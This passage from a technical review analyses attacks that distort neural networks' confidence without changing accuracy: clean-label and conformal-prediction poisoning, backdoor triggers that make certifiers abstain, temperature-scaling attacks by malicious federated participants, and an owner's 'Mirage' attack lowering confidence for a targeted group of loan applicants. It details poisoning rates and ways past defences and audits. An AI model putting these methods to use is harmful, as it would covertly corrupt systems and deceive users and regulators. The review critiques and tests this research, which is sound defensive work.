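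Zhao and colleagues found that when they corrupted the labels of some classes more than others, networks tended to be underconfident on the noisier classes and overconfident on the cleaner ones. A single temperature cannot correct both, so they proposed fitting a separate one for each predicted class, and reported that this improved average and worst-class calibration. An attacker who knows that the victim uses one temperature could concentrate the wrong labels in a few classes, so that recalibration spreads the remaining error across the others.

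### Poison aimed at chosen inputs

Random label flips must change a large share of the labels because they are spread across the whole input space. Deliberate attacks on confidence use much less poisoned data and concentrate its effect on a few inputs. Several build on gradient matching, which Geiping (2020) used in *Witches' Brew* to make networks misclassify one chosen image.

The attacker first works out which change to the network's weights would make it give the wrong answer on the target image. They then slightly alter ordinary training images, leaving the labels correct, so that the gradient on those images points in the same direction. When the victim trains on them, each update moves the weights slightly towards the attacker's goal. The attacker needs no access during training and does not alter the target image. The method works on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard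 collection of over a million photographs, when a small fraction of the data is poisoned.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, attacked a model's confidence rather than its answers. Their target is an out-of-domain input, one that belongs to none of the classes the model knows. The model should have low confidence on such an input, so that the system rejects it. Their correctly labeled poison creates a region of false high confidence around one chosen input, and the system then accepts it. They tested the attack on image benchmarks and COVID-19 misinformation detection, and report that it left overall performance intact.

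This shows that data alone can raise a model's confidence on an unaltered input. It is little evidence of systematic overconfidence, though, because the attack is designed to affect one point and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Measuring calibration on ordinary test inputs can't reveal the effect either. A standard test set doesn't contain out-of-domain inputs, since they have no right answer among the model's classes.

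### Poisoning conformal prediction sets

Some systems report a set of possible labels instead of a confidence. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true label with a stated probability, called the coverage, which is usually 90%. The developer needs a trained model and a separate labelled dataset, called the calibration set.

The method begins with a score for how badly a label fits an input, commonly 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. The developer calculates this score for the true label of every calibration example and finds the threshold below which about 90% of the scores fall. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold, and a larger set signals more uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 0.92 and the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Their scores are 0.16,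 0.89 and 0.96, so the set contains the first two classes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, designed poison that changes the size of these sets. In their main setting, the attacker cannot see the victim's model or training data but can train a model on similar data. The attacker chooses target inputs and works out what change in the weights would shrink or enlarge the sets for those inputs. As in gradient matching, the attacker then alters training images slightly so that training on them produces that change. The objective also includes terms that keep the model's answer correct and the true label in the set, so that the attack escapes the usual checks.

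Li and colleagues trained each victim model from scratch with new random weights. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% of the data cut the average set size on the target inputs from 2.0 labels to about 1.04 under one scoring rule, and from 2.84 to about 1.3 under another. Coverage stayed close to that of the clean model, and most answers did not change. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced set size by 36% under the first scoring rule. Li and colleagues also tested three defences designed for attacks that cause wrong answers. Under the best of them, the 2% attack still reduced set size by about a third.

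Images with random noise also shrank the sets, by up to nearly a third in the 2% comparison, so part of the effect may come from adding almost any altered images to training. Still, the designed poison did clearly better. In a separate experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it enlarged the sets.

The test inputs are unaltered and the attacker supplies only data, so the experiment has two of the three features of a systematic attack. It lacks the third, breadth, because the reported changes are for the targeted inputs. Li and colleagues say they wanted to leave uncertainty on other inputs unchanged.

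Extending the attack to every input would be harder because of the calibration set. If that set is clean and resembles the test inputs, average coverage stays near 90% whatever the attacker does to the model. A prediction set that contains only the model's answer covers the true label only when the model is right, so a model with 80% accuracy can't reach 90% coverage with single-label sets on every input. But coverage can still fall sharply for a small group of inputs without changing the average. If it falls to 50% for a group that makes up 5% of inputs, coverage of about 92% on the rest keeps the average at 90%.

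Li and colleagues poison the training part of the data, but an attacker could also add examples to the calibration set. The effect follows from the definition of the threshold. If 5% of the calibration set consists of mislabelled examples with very high scores, the threshold moves from the 90th percentile of the clean scores to the 94.7th, and the prediction sets grow. If the added examples have very low scores instead, the threshold moves only to the 89.5th percentile. At 10%, the threshold moves to the 100th percentile with high scores and the 88.9th with low ones. Again, an attacker needs far fewer added examples to make a system seem unsure than to make it seem sure.

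### Making a certified classifier abstain

A network certifier checks whether any small change to an input, within a fixed size limit, could change the model's answer. If the certifier cannot rule this out, the system abstains. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, trained models to fail this check on inputs with a trigger, a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the top left corner.

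The paper tests two versions of the attack, and both need the trigger patch at test time. The direct version changes the training loss, so it requires control of the training procedure. The paper's headline result, a 95-percentage-point drop in the share of inputs the certifier approves, comes from this version. In the indirect version, the attacker only adds data: images with the patch and random labels, equal in number to 1% of the clean training set. The model can't learn a consistent answer for images with the patch, so the gaps between its logits shrink and the certifier rejects these images.

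With ordinary training on handwritten digits, the indirect version cut the share of triggered images that passed the check from 88.3% to 15.6%. Accuracy on images without the patch stayed at about 98%. (In another experiment with the same settings and poisoning rate, the share fell to 3.5%, so results can vary a good deal between runs.)

So little poison is enough because the trigger is a patch that almost no clean training image has, so nearly all the training examples with the patch are poison. If the attacker instead put the same random labels on ordinary images, only about 1% of the ordinary examples would be poison, and under the limit on flexible models the attacker could move the average probability by only about 1 percentage point.

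Lorenz and colleagues treat the effect on images without the patch as a side issue. With ordinary training on German traffic signs, 1% poison reduced the share of these clean images that passed the check from 46.7% to 38.4%, and accuracy from 92.1% to 91.4%. With a stricter check, the share fell from 18.7% to 11.0%. A system that abstained whenever the check failed would have abstained on another 8% or so of its ordinary inputs, with almost the same accuracy. Networks trained specifically to pass the check changed by a point or less.

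This side effect can occur without underconfidence, because whether an answer passes depends on both the gap between the logits and how quickly the logits change with the input. A model can become more sensitive to its input without reporting lower confidence. Lorenz and colleagues didn't measure confidence directly. The drop might also partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs, although it appeared under both standard training and training on deliberately perturbed images.

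### Turning a harmful gradient into training data

An attacker who controls part of the training procedure can send a harmful gradient directly, but one who supplies only data has to find examples that produce it. Earlier work had proved that the two kinds of attack are equivalent for convex losses, such as that of logistic regression. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tested whether data can do comparable damage in neural networks, where no such proof exists.

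At each training step, their attacker calculates a harmful gradient from the model's current weights and some similar data. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of arbitrary images until their gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one. These images join the next batch of training data, and the victim computes the gradients as usual.

When poison made up 1% of each batch, training a small image network on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent diverged in three of four runs, and in those runs the network ended up no better than chance. The most effective attack starts from the average clean gradient and shifts each component by a multiple of its normal variation, so that the result doesn't stand out too much.

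The same poison did not destroy the network when the victim trained it with Adam, a common method that rescales each update. With 1% poison, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to about 66.3%. With 20% poison, it was about 62%, and training took several times as long to reach it. The attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to resemble real ones.

The aim was to ruin accuracy, and nobody seems to have used this method to change confidence. In principle it could carry over. Let g be the average gradient on clean data, and let δ be the extra push that would make the model miscalibrated. A participant who controls the loss can add δ directly. If poison makes up a share a of the batch, its average gradient has to be

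$$g_{\text{poison}}=g+\frac{\delta}{a}$$

If only 1% of the training examples are poisoned, each must supply 100 times the extra push it would need to supply if all of them were poisoned. Whether it can depends on the direction of the push because, as in logistic regression, mislabelled examples can push strongly towards lower confidence, while correctly labelled ones usually push only weakly towards higher confidence.

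An attack on confidence would need only a small, steady push, whereas the original attack had to make training collapse. The original's failure against Adam therefore doesn't rule out an attack on confidence.

The attacker in these experiments has far more access than someone who uploads images to a website, because they can see the model's weights and add new images at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now and leave attacks with fewer interventions to future work. Someone who poisons a dataset once has to choose examples that keep working as the weights change. Gradient matching does this for one image, where few clean examples counteract the poison, whereas the whole clean dataset counteracts an attack on confidence across all inputs.

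### The test that is missing

No published experiment appears to show an attacker who supplies only data deliberately shifting a model's calibration across ordinary inputs while maintaining its accuracy. In the main demonstrations of such a shift, participants in federated training or the model's owner change the training procedure itself.

Khan and Misri's 10% run would need only modest changes to become a proper test of poisoning for underconfidence. The researchers would keep the recalibration labels clean, train several models on clean and corrupted data with the same code, and compare the signed gaps. Lowering the poisoning rate would then show how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

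To cause overconfidence, an attacker would need a different kind of poison, because random label flips raise overconfidence mainly by reducing accuracy. One option is to relabel the examples with minority labels, as the theory suggests. To find these examples in a real dataset, the attacker could train a model on similar data and look for training examples whose labels disagree with the model's predictions. Some of these labels would be errors, so correcting them might also improve accuracy.

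## Experiments in which participants in federated training distort confidence

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many participants, such as phones or hospitals, without collecting the data in one place. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. They train it for a few steps on their own data and return their updates. The server averages the updates into a new model, usually giving more weight to participants with more data. The server has no access to the data or the training, so it can do little to check how a participant produced an update.

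A malicious participant can do everything a data-only attacker can, and can also directly influence the joint model's weights. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that a participant can use this influence to plant a backdoor, and can even replace the joint model while keeping it equally accurate on its main task. In *Temperature Scaling Attack* (2026), Lee, Jin and colleagues used the same kind of access to change confidence on clean inputs. Their attackers train on real data with correct labels and change only the training temperature and the learning rate (the size of each training step).

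### Training at one temperature and deploying at another

The attackers divide the logits by a temperature τ before computing the loss, and training enlarges the logits to make up for the division. The finished model runs at temperature 1, so the logits stay large. A training temperature above 1 therefore raises confidence, whereas in recalibration a temperature above 1 lowers it.

With two classes, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let z be the logit of class 1, p the true probability of that class, and s the sigmoid function. Cross-entropy is lowest when the tempered probability s(z/τ) equals p, so training drives the logit to

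$$z=\tau\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a true probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about 2.197, which gives these results if every participant trains at the same temperature:

| Training temperature | Logit after training | Confidence at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10.99 | 0.99998 |

The attack raises the odds to the power τ. At temperature τ = 5, true odds of 9 to 1 become reported odds of 59,049 to 1. The logit keeps its sign, so the answer stays the same.

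Honest participants pull the logit back towards 2.20. The gradient of the tempered loss with respect to the logit is (s(z/τ) − y)/τ, where y is 1 or 0 depending on the label. The attackers multiply their learning rate by τ, which cancels the division by τ outside the bracket. If they contribute a share a of the averaged update, and everyone has similar data and takes one step per round, training settles where

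$$(1-a)\,\bigl(s(z)-p\bigr)+a\,\bigl(s(z/\tau)-p\bigr)=0$$

When a quarter of the participants are malicious and the true probability is 0.9, the deployed model's confidence is about 0.975 at temperature 5 and 0.867 at temperature 0.2. After the honest participants' influence, about three quarters of the intended rise remains, but only about a ninth of the intended drop.

The drop is small because the tempered probability at a temperature of 0.2 is already almost 1, so lowering the temperature further has almost no effect. However low the attackers set it, confidence cannot fall below (p − a)/(1 − a), which is 0.867 here. But once the attackers' share reaches 2(1 − p), or 20% in this example, a high enough temperature can bring confidence as close to 1 as they like. These attackers can therefore cause overconfidence more easily than underconfidence, while the reverse is true for data-only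 attackers.

### Results on three image datasets

Lee and colleagues simulated 50 participants whose data contained different mixes of classes. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five participants at random, and each of them trained for five steps. In the main experiments, 13 of the 50 were malicious, which the paper rounds to 25%. About a fifth of rounds should therefore include no attackers, and about a tenth should have a majority of attackers.

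The table gives averages over five random seeds, in percentage points. At temperature 1 everyone trains honestly.

| Dataset | Attackers' temperature | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.2 | 91.40 | 86.12 | +5.28 | 5.29 |
| | 1 | 91.57 | 88.51 | +3.06 | 3.11 |
| | 2 | 91.46 | 92.02 | −0.56 | 0.85 |
| | 5 | 91.09 | 96.10 | −5.01 | 5.02 |
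| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.27 | 60.55 | +7.72 | 7.72 |
| | 1 | 68.55 | 69.39 | −0.84 | 1.56 |
| | 5 | 67.63 | 81.06 | −13.43 | 13.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 35.63 | 43.56 | −7.93 | 7.93 |
| | 1 | 36.24 | 51.83 | −15.59 | 15.59 |
| | 5 | 37.57 | 75.75 | −38.18 | 38.19 |

CIFAR-10 is the clearest case because the honest model was almost calibrated. Temperature 5 raised mean confidence by nearly 12 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, not much more than the ordinary variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, ECE more than doubled while accuracy rose slightly, but that model was wrong on nearly two thirds of the test images, which left much room for overconfidence. It is harder to judge from these experiments how a highly accurate model would respond. The closest case is MNIST, where the attack used a little over half of the available room.

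Overconfidence was easier to produce on all three datasets, as the two-class calculation predicts. On MNIST, temperature 5 moved the signed gap by 8 points, compared with only 2 for temperature 0.2.

Some of the attacks improved calibration, because they offset the miscalibration the model would have had without them. The honest MNIST model was underconfident, so attackers training at temperature 2 raised its confidence and cut ECE from 3.11% to 0.85%. On CIFAR-100, where the honest model was badly overconfident, temperature 0.25 roughly halved ECE. None of the low temperatures made that model underconfident on average, but at 0.2 the results varied widely between seeds, with a mean signed gap of −2.93 points and a standard deviation of 13.94.

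An attacker may not know that starting point in advance. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that averaging can itself lower confidence. The joint model's probabilities were more spread out than those of the participants' own models, especially when participants held different kinds of data. This may be why the honest MNIST model was underconfident.

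The earlier paper also recommends training temperatures below 1 for honest participants. On CIFAR-100, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised accuracy from 28.25% to 30.63% and reduced the rounds needed to reach a preset accuracy target from 200 to 152. A participant who trains at a temperature other than 1 is therefore not necessarily an attacker. By the calculation above, an operator who followed this advice and deployed the model at temperature 1 could make it underconfident even with no attacker.

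### How many attackers and how high a temperature

When Lee and colleagues raised the attackers' share from 10% to 40%, accuracy barely changed. At 10%, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy already differed visibly from the honest model's, and at 40% the difference reached about 18 or 19 points in either direction. At 40%, however, 20 of the 50 participants are attackers, and they would be a majority of the five participants selected in nearly a third of rounds.

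Shares of this size are common in research on federated attacks. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) also assumes that 25% of participants are malicious. Whether such shares are realistic depends on the system. One dishonest member makes up 10% of a ten-hospital consortium, but an attacker would need 100,000 compromised devices to reach 10% of a network of a million phones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that controlling training on a phone may require bypassing its built-in protections.

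The attackers also cannot raise the temperature indefinitely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall noticeably at a temperature of around 10. Lee and colleagues attribute this to gradients becoming too weak to carry information about the classes, but the higher learning rate makes up for much of that weakening. Another likely cause is that a very high temperature makes all the tempered probabilities nearly equal. Every example then influences the model about equally, including those it already classifies well, so training no longer concentrates on the mistakes.

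Other changes to the set-up mattered less. Making the participants' data less similar lowered accuracy and shifted the honest model's calibration, but high temperatures still raised confidence and low ones reduced it. Temperature had the same effects when the learning rate was changed moderately.

### A participant who can change only labels

Lee and colleagues leave to future work an attacker who can alter data or labels but not the training code. The two-class calculation gives some idea of what that attacker could do. On the same inputs, a tempered update has the same effect as an honest update computed on altered labels, provided that the share of class 1 labels is

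$$r=p+s(z)-s(z/\tau)$$

For the underconfidence attack at temperature 0.2, with p = 0.9 and a quarter of participants malicious, r is about 0.77. The attackers could get the same result by running the standard code and changing 13 of every 100 labels from class 1 to class 0. For the overconfidence attack at temperature 5, r would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. They could at most give all their examples label 1, which would raise confidence from 0.90 to 0.925, a third of the rise from changing the temperature.

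So control of the training code matters mainly for overconfidence, at least in this simplified case. An attacker who can also choose new inputs has more options, and a real network shares its weights across inputs. Nobody appears to have run the label-only version in a federated system and measured calibration.

### The convergence theorem

Lee and colleagues support the attack with a theorem meant to explain why training under attack still resembles honest training. If every participant keeps the same ratio β of learning rate to temperature, the theorem bounds how far training is from settling:

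$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=0}^{R-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(F(\theta_0)-F^*)}{\beta E R}+\frac{\beta L\sigma^2}{M}+\beta^2L^2E^2\Gamma^2$$

F is the participants' average loss, F* is its lowest value, and θ_t is the model's weights in round t of R. E is the number of local steps, and M is the number of participants per round. L limits how quickly the gradient can change, σ² measures the noise in the gradients, and Γ² measures how much participants' gradients differ. The bound has the same form as the usual one for honest federated training, and the temperature appears only through β.

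The proof assumes that each participant's gradient is, on average, the gradient of its ordinary loss, but the attackers' gradients violate this assumption. In the two-class example, the calibrated model has p = 0.9 and s(z) = 0.9, so the ordinary gradient is zero on average. At temperature 5, however, the attackers' gradient is 0.61 − 0.90 = −0.29 after the learning-rate adjustment, so they keep pushing the logit up.

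To get round this, the proof treats the tempered gradient as approximately the ordinary gradient divided by τ, based on a lemma that bounds the curvature of the tempered loss. Bounded curvature means the gradient changes slowly, but it doesn't mean the two gradients point the same way. If the approximation were exact, the attackers would send the same updates as honest participants and the attack would do nothing. Lee, Zhang and colleagues had themselves pointed out in the earlier paper that temperature, unlike the learning rate, changes the direction of the updates as well as their size.

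Taken literally, the theorem implies that the attack fails. If all participants have similar data, β is small and training runs for enough rounds, the right-hand side goes to zero, so training must approach a point where the gradient of the ordinary loss is zero. In the two-class example, the calibrated model is the only such point.

A sounder argument would start from the loss the attackers actually minimise, which is τ times the tempered cross-entropy. Its gradient is the one they use, so standard results can show that training settles at a minimum (or at least a stationary point) of the mixture of honest and tempered losses. That point can be miscalibrated, as in the experiments. The curvature of the attackers' loss in the logit is at most 1/(4τ). This bound is a fifth of the ordinary maximum at τ = 5 and five times it at τ = 0.2, which fits the erratic results at low temperatures on CIFAR-100.

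None of this undermines the measurements. It does mean that the claim that the attack is hard to notice rests on experiments alone.

### What the tested defences did

Many federated defences check for updates that point in unusual directions. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between honest and malicious updates on CIFAR-10 after ten local steps. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was at least about 0.93 for the tempered updates, but typically about 0.2 or lower for updates from two conventional attacks, adding noise and shifting the labels.

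Without the learning-rate adjustment, the tempered updates drifted away from the honest direction as local steps accumulated, and the drift was larger at temperature 0.2 than at 5.

Even at a similarity of 0.93, the malicious update has a component perpendicular to the honest update that is more than a third as long as the malicious update itself. This component can add up if the attackers push it in the same direction every round. A server could hardly reject every update with a similarity below, say, 0.95, because honest participants with different data will also send updates that differ from one another.

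The attacked models' internal features and logits were also about as similar to an honest model's as those of honest models trained from different seeds. But both comparison attacks aim to damage accuracy, so they are easy to distinguish from an attack that preserves it. Lee and colleagues did not include a closer comparison, in which a participant multiplies the weights and biases of the model's last layer by a positive constant. This scales every logit without changing any answers.

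They also conclude, from a plot of accuracy by round, that monitoring standard measures of training progress is unlikely to expose the attack. But the overconfidence attacks at temperature 5 raised the loss on test data (NLL) from 0.89 to 1.12 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.71 to 4.15 on CIFAR-100. The underconfidence attacks changed it little, raising it to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 at temperature 0.2 and lowering it slightly on CIFAR-100. A server with labelled test data would therefore have had a warning only of the overconfidence attacks, though loss can also rise in clean training.

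Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of suspicious updates. The three rules tested gave mixed results:

| Rule | How it treats updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Gives more weight to updates that agree with one computed on trusted data | Kept accuracy much better than the other two; reduced overconfidence but left strong underconfidence |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other | Accuracy fell below about 50%; confidence still shifted |
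| MultiKrum | Keeps the updates closest to the majority | Accuracy fell below about 50%; confidence still shifted |

Lee and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the rules discarding too much of what honest participants had learned. The set-up may also be unusually difficult for MultiKrum, because it has only five updates to compare and sometimes most of them are malicious.

### Why one temperature does not undo the attack

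If every participant trained at temperature 5, dividing the logits by 5 at deployment would restore the right confidences exactly. Lee and colleagues tested whether recalibration with 10 to 500 labelled samples also works when attackers are a minority. Temperature scaling was the most effective of four methods, but it did not consistently restore the clean model's calibration.

This is partly because honest and malicious participants together do not rescale all logits by the same factor. The following figures come from the two-class calculation, in which a quarter of participants train at temperature 5.

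| True probability | Confidence after the attack | Temperature needed to repair it | Confidence if the operator uses 1.67 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.749 | 1.29 | 0.658 |
| 0.90 | 0.975 | 1.67 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | above 0.999999 | 3.46 | 0.9999 |

The attack inflates the logits of easy inputs far more than those of hard ones. A temperature that suits the middle row leaves easy inputs overconfident and makes hard ones underconfident.

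Fitting a temperature usually means minimising negative log-likelihood, which does not force mean confidence to equal accuracy, so some of the signed gap between them can remain even with unlimited data. Ten labelled samples also give a model's accuracy only to within about 15 points.

The other three methods, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, helped little and in several cases made the signed gap larger. Histogram binning should have brought the signed gap within a few points of zero if the 500 samples resembled the test data. A mismatch between the two sets could explain the failure, and Lee and colleagues note that representative validation data are hard to get in federated systems. Until someone repeats the test with matched data, the result is weak evidence that the attack resists these methods.

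### What happens at a fixed threshold

To estimate the practical consequences, Lee and colleagues trained a network to recognise abnormal heart rhythms in the MIT-BIH database, a standard collection of heart recordings. Training took 20 rounds. The paper gives the number of participants as 10 in one place and 20 in another. The researchers assumed that a clinician checks every prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold.

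At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the honest model sent 1,647 correct predictions for unnecessary checks, and attackers at temperature 0.2 raised this to 8,465. The honest model also let 250 wrong predictions through unchecked, and attackers at temperature 5 raised this to 1,812. The paper's abstract describes the second result as a 7.2-fold increase in missed critical cases, but the count includes every wrong prediction that went unchecked, and some of those may have been false alarms about healthy patients.

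The damage depends on the clinic keeping the same threshold. In the two-class calculation, inputs with a higher true probability still get a higher confidence after the attack, so a clinic that always checked the tenth of its cases with the lowest confidence would check the same cases as before.

Another test used DETR, an object detector, fine-tuned on street scenes. DETR makes 100 candidate detections per image and discards those it scores as likely to contain no object. With the same cut-off throughout, training at temperature 0.2 produced far too many boxes, and training at temperature 5 left almost none. Because the boxes are the detector's output, the training changed its answers as well as its calibration.

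The last example is a single passage generated by GPT-2, an older language model, after it was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles at a training temperature of 0.5. The text was repetitive and contained garbled words. If every participant had trained this way, the effect would in theory be the same as sampling from an honestly trained model at temperature 2, which also makes unlikely words more common. The passage shows that the probabilities changed, but one example isn't enough to tell how often the text would degrade.

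### Replications and later defences

No independent group appears to have repeated the attack, and no published work has tested later defences against it. *FedEMA-Distill* (2026) describes a method for combining participants' predictions and reports an ECE of about 0.06, compared with about 0.10 for plain averaging. Its experiment with malicious participants measured only accuracy, so it is not known whether calibration would still be better under attack.

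*FedLNS* (2026) tracks the uncertainty of federated language models as the share of malicious participants grows. As that share rose from 0% to 40%, the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads its probability) rose by 1% under the paper's defence and by 48% under averaging that limits the size of each update. However, the attackers corrupted the training targets, and entropy alone does not show whether confidence matches accuracy. The models also performed poorly, with a perplexity above 1,200, which is about the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 1,200 possible next tokens.

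*Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) proposes a defence that assesses participants by confidence scores computed on their own training data, and tests it with up to 75% of participants malicious. The attacks tested included randomly reassigning labels, which damages accuracy. Someone who controls a device's training code could presumably also report a false confidence score.

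Recalibration has the same weakness if the server relies on participants for it. In federated conformal prediction, participants send statistics that the server uses to set the threshold for its prediction sets. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a small malicious minority can undermine the coverage guarantee by sending false statistics, without altering the model. Its method limits their influence and provably keeps coverage close to the intended level. The method protects the step after training, but the prediction sets could still become larger or smaller if attackers had already distorted the model's probabilities.

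## Experiments in which the model's owner lowers confidence for a chosen group

A model's owner controls the data, the loss and the weights, and doesn't have to outweigh contributions from honest participants. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest owner could misuse this control, and tests an attack called Mirage.

Their example is a lender whose software abstains when the model's confidence is low. The lender wants to avoid a certain group of applicants, but openly refusing them could attract regulators, so it trains the model to be unsure about that group. The software then refers these applicants to a convoluted review or sets them demanding requirements, which deters them. Regulators see fewer outright refusals, and each referral looks like ordinary caution.

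The model's answers for these applicants remain as accurate as before, so accuracy checks do not reveal the lowered confidence, and the lender can still tell which of them would probably repay.

A lender that runs the model on its own servers could simply report false confidence values. Mirage matters when someone verifies that the reported values come from the model, as in the audit that the same paper proposes, because the low confidence then has to be in the weights.

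### Adding a region of doubt by hand

Rabanser and colleagues first prove that such weights exist. They take any feed-forward network and a box of inputs, defined by lower and upper limits on chosen features, such as an age between 18 and 35. They then add neurons that detect whether an input is in the box and pass the result to the output layer. If f(x) is the original network's vector of logits, the new network computes

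$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)+c & \text{inside the box}\\ f(x) & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

where c is any vector of non-negative constants, one for each class. Requiring them to be non-negative costs the owner nothing, because lowering one logit by 2 gives the same probabilities as raising all the others by 2.

The logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.84. Adding 0, 1.5 and 2.5 turns them into 3, 2.5 and 2.5, which lowers the confidence to 0.45 without changing the answer. But the same constants are added for every input in the box, so an input with logits 2, 1.5 and 0 ends up with 2, 3 and 2.5, and its answer changes. The lemma therefore guarantees unchanged answers only outside the box. To keep the answers inside the box unchanged too, the owner would need many smaller boxes with different constants, which takes more neurons.

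The lemma also can't be exactly true at the edge of the box, because the added neurons' output changes continuously with the input and can't jump from 0 to c. It has to rise across a margin, but the owner can make that margin as thin as they like, so this matters little in practice.

A bigger limitation is that the proof constructs the weights by hand. It doesn't show that training would produce them, and it doesn't cover an attacker who supplies only data.

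### The loss that lowers confidence

In the practical attack, the owner trains and calibrates a model normally, then fine-tunes it with two losses. Outside the chosen region, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Inside it, the loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This pulls the model's probabilities towards a target that depends on a number e between 0 and 1:

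$$t(\ell)=\begin{cases}e+\dfrac{1-e}{C} & \text{if } \ell \text{ is the true label}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-e}{C} & \text{for every other label}\end{cases}$$

With a small e, the target is nearly uniform, but the true label still leads every other label by exactly e. With 20 classes and e = 0.15, the target gives the true label 0.15 + 0.85/20 = 0.1925 and each wrong label 0.0425. The model still predicts the right label, but its confidence would fall below almost any threshold. With two classes and e = 0.10, the true label gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45.

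With two classes, a model's confidence in its prediction can't fall below 0.5, so some borderline cases outside the region will also have confidence near 0.55. This makes the targeted group harder to distinguish from everyone else.

The owner can also limit the added uncertainty to labels that people might plausibly confuse. With five plausible labels and e = 0.15, the target confidence is 0.32, and the probabilities would probably look more like genuine uncertainty to an inspector. Another proposed variant gives the true label a probability of e and divides the rest among the wrong labels by chosen weights. As written, this variant can make a wrong label the most likely one. With two classes and e = 0.10, for example, the wrong label gets a probability of 0.90.

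For models that predict a number with an error range, Rabanser and colleagues use a large variance as the target instead. In a small artificial example, the true noise in the chosen region has a standard deviation between about 0.21 and 0.34, and they train the model towards 2. The attacked model's error range widened sharply there. Inside the region, the loss as written contains only the variance penalty, so it does not train the model to keep the predicted number accurate.

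### The same target in label smoothing

Mirage's target has the same form as the one in label smoothing, a common way to reduce overfitting. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes label smoothing as mixing each training label with a uniform distribution that has weight α. Setting e = 1 − α gives Mirage's target. With 20 classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the true label a probability of 0.905, whereas Mirage at e = 0.15 is equivalent to α = 0.85. Label smoothing also differs from Mirage in that it applies to every training example and is meant to improve accuracy.

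Label smoothing can make abstention work less well. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers and segmentation models with different amounts of smoothing, and found that more smoothing made confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, a model trained with smoothing would have had to abstain on nearly every image to keep errors to 1% of the answers it accepted.

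They trace this to the gradients. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing pushes down the logit of the predicted class with an average extra force of

$$\alpha\left(q-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

where q is the true probability that the prediction is right. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the force is about 0.095 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time and 0.030 for one that is right 30% of the time. Good answers therefore lose more confidence than doubtful ones. (This concerns the ranking of answers, and label smoothing may still improve calibration.)

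A developer who uses label smoothing can make a model worse at deciding when to abstain without meaning to. But label smoothing treats all training examples alike, so the developer could not easily blame it for a model that is unsure about only one group.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on artificial data, two image datasets and two tables of personal records. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, such as trees, and the model predicted the broader class. The model sorted UTKFace's photographs of faces into 12 age groups. The accuracies are percentages, measured before and after the attack.

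| Dataset and task | Chosen region | Share of data | Target confidence | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 3 classes | A rectangle within one class | 5.31% | 0.43 | 97.62 → 97.58 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.00% | 0.19 | 83.98 → 83.92 | 91.98 → 92.15 |
| UTKFace, 12 age groups | White men | 22.92% | 0.22 | 56.91 → 56.98 | 61.68 → 61.75 |
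| Credit, loan repaid or not | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.16% | 0.60 | 91.71 → 91.78 | 93.61 → 93.73 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 or not | Married, in a professional speciality | 8.39% | 0.55 | 85.02 → 84.93 | 76.32 → 76.25 |

Accuracy never changed by more than 0.17 points, while confidence in each region fell towards its target. Mirage also lowered confidence in other regions, including orchids, women's faces and loans above $20,000.

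The decimal places overstate the precision of the results for small regions. The CIFAR-100 test set has only 100 willow images, so a change of 0.17 points is less than one image, and a real change of a point or two could go unnoticed. The UTKFace region contains nearly a quarter of the data, so it is better evidence that accuracy was preserved.

If confidence fell only on willows, average confidence over the whole CIFAR-100 test set would fall by less than 1 percentage point. But Rabanser and colleagues report slight underconfidence even on test data outside the region, probably because a trained network's output changes smoothly, so lowering confidence in the region also lowers it on nearby inputs.

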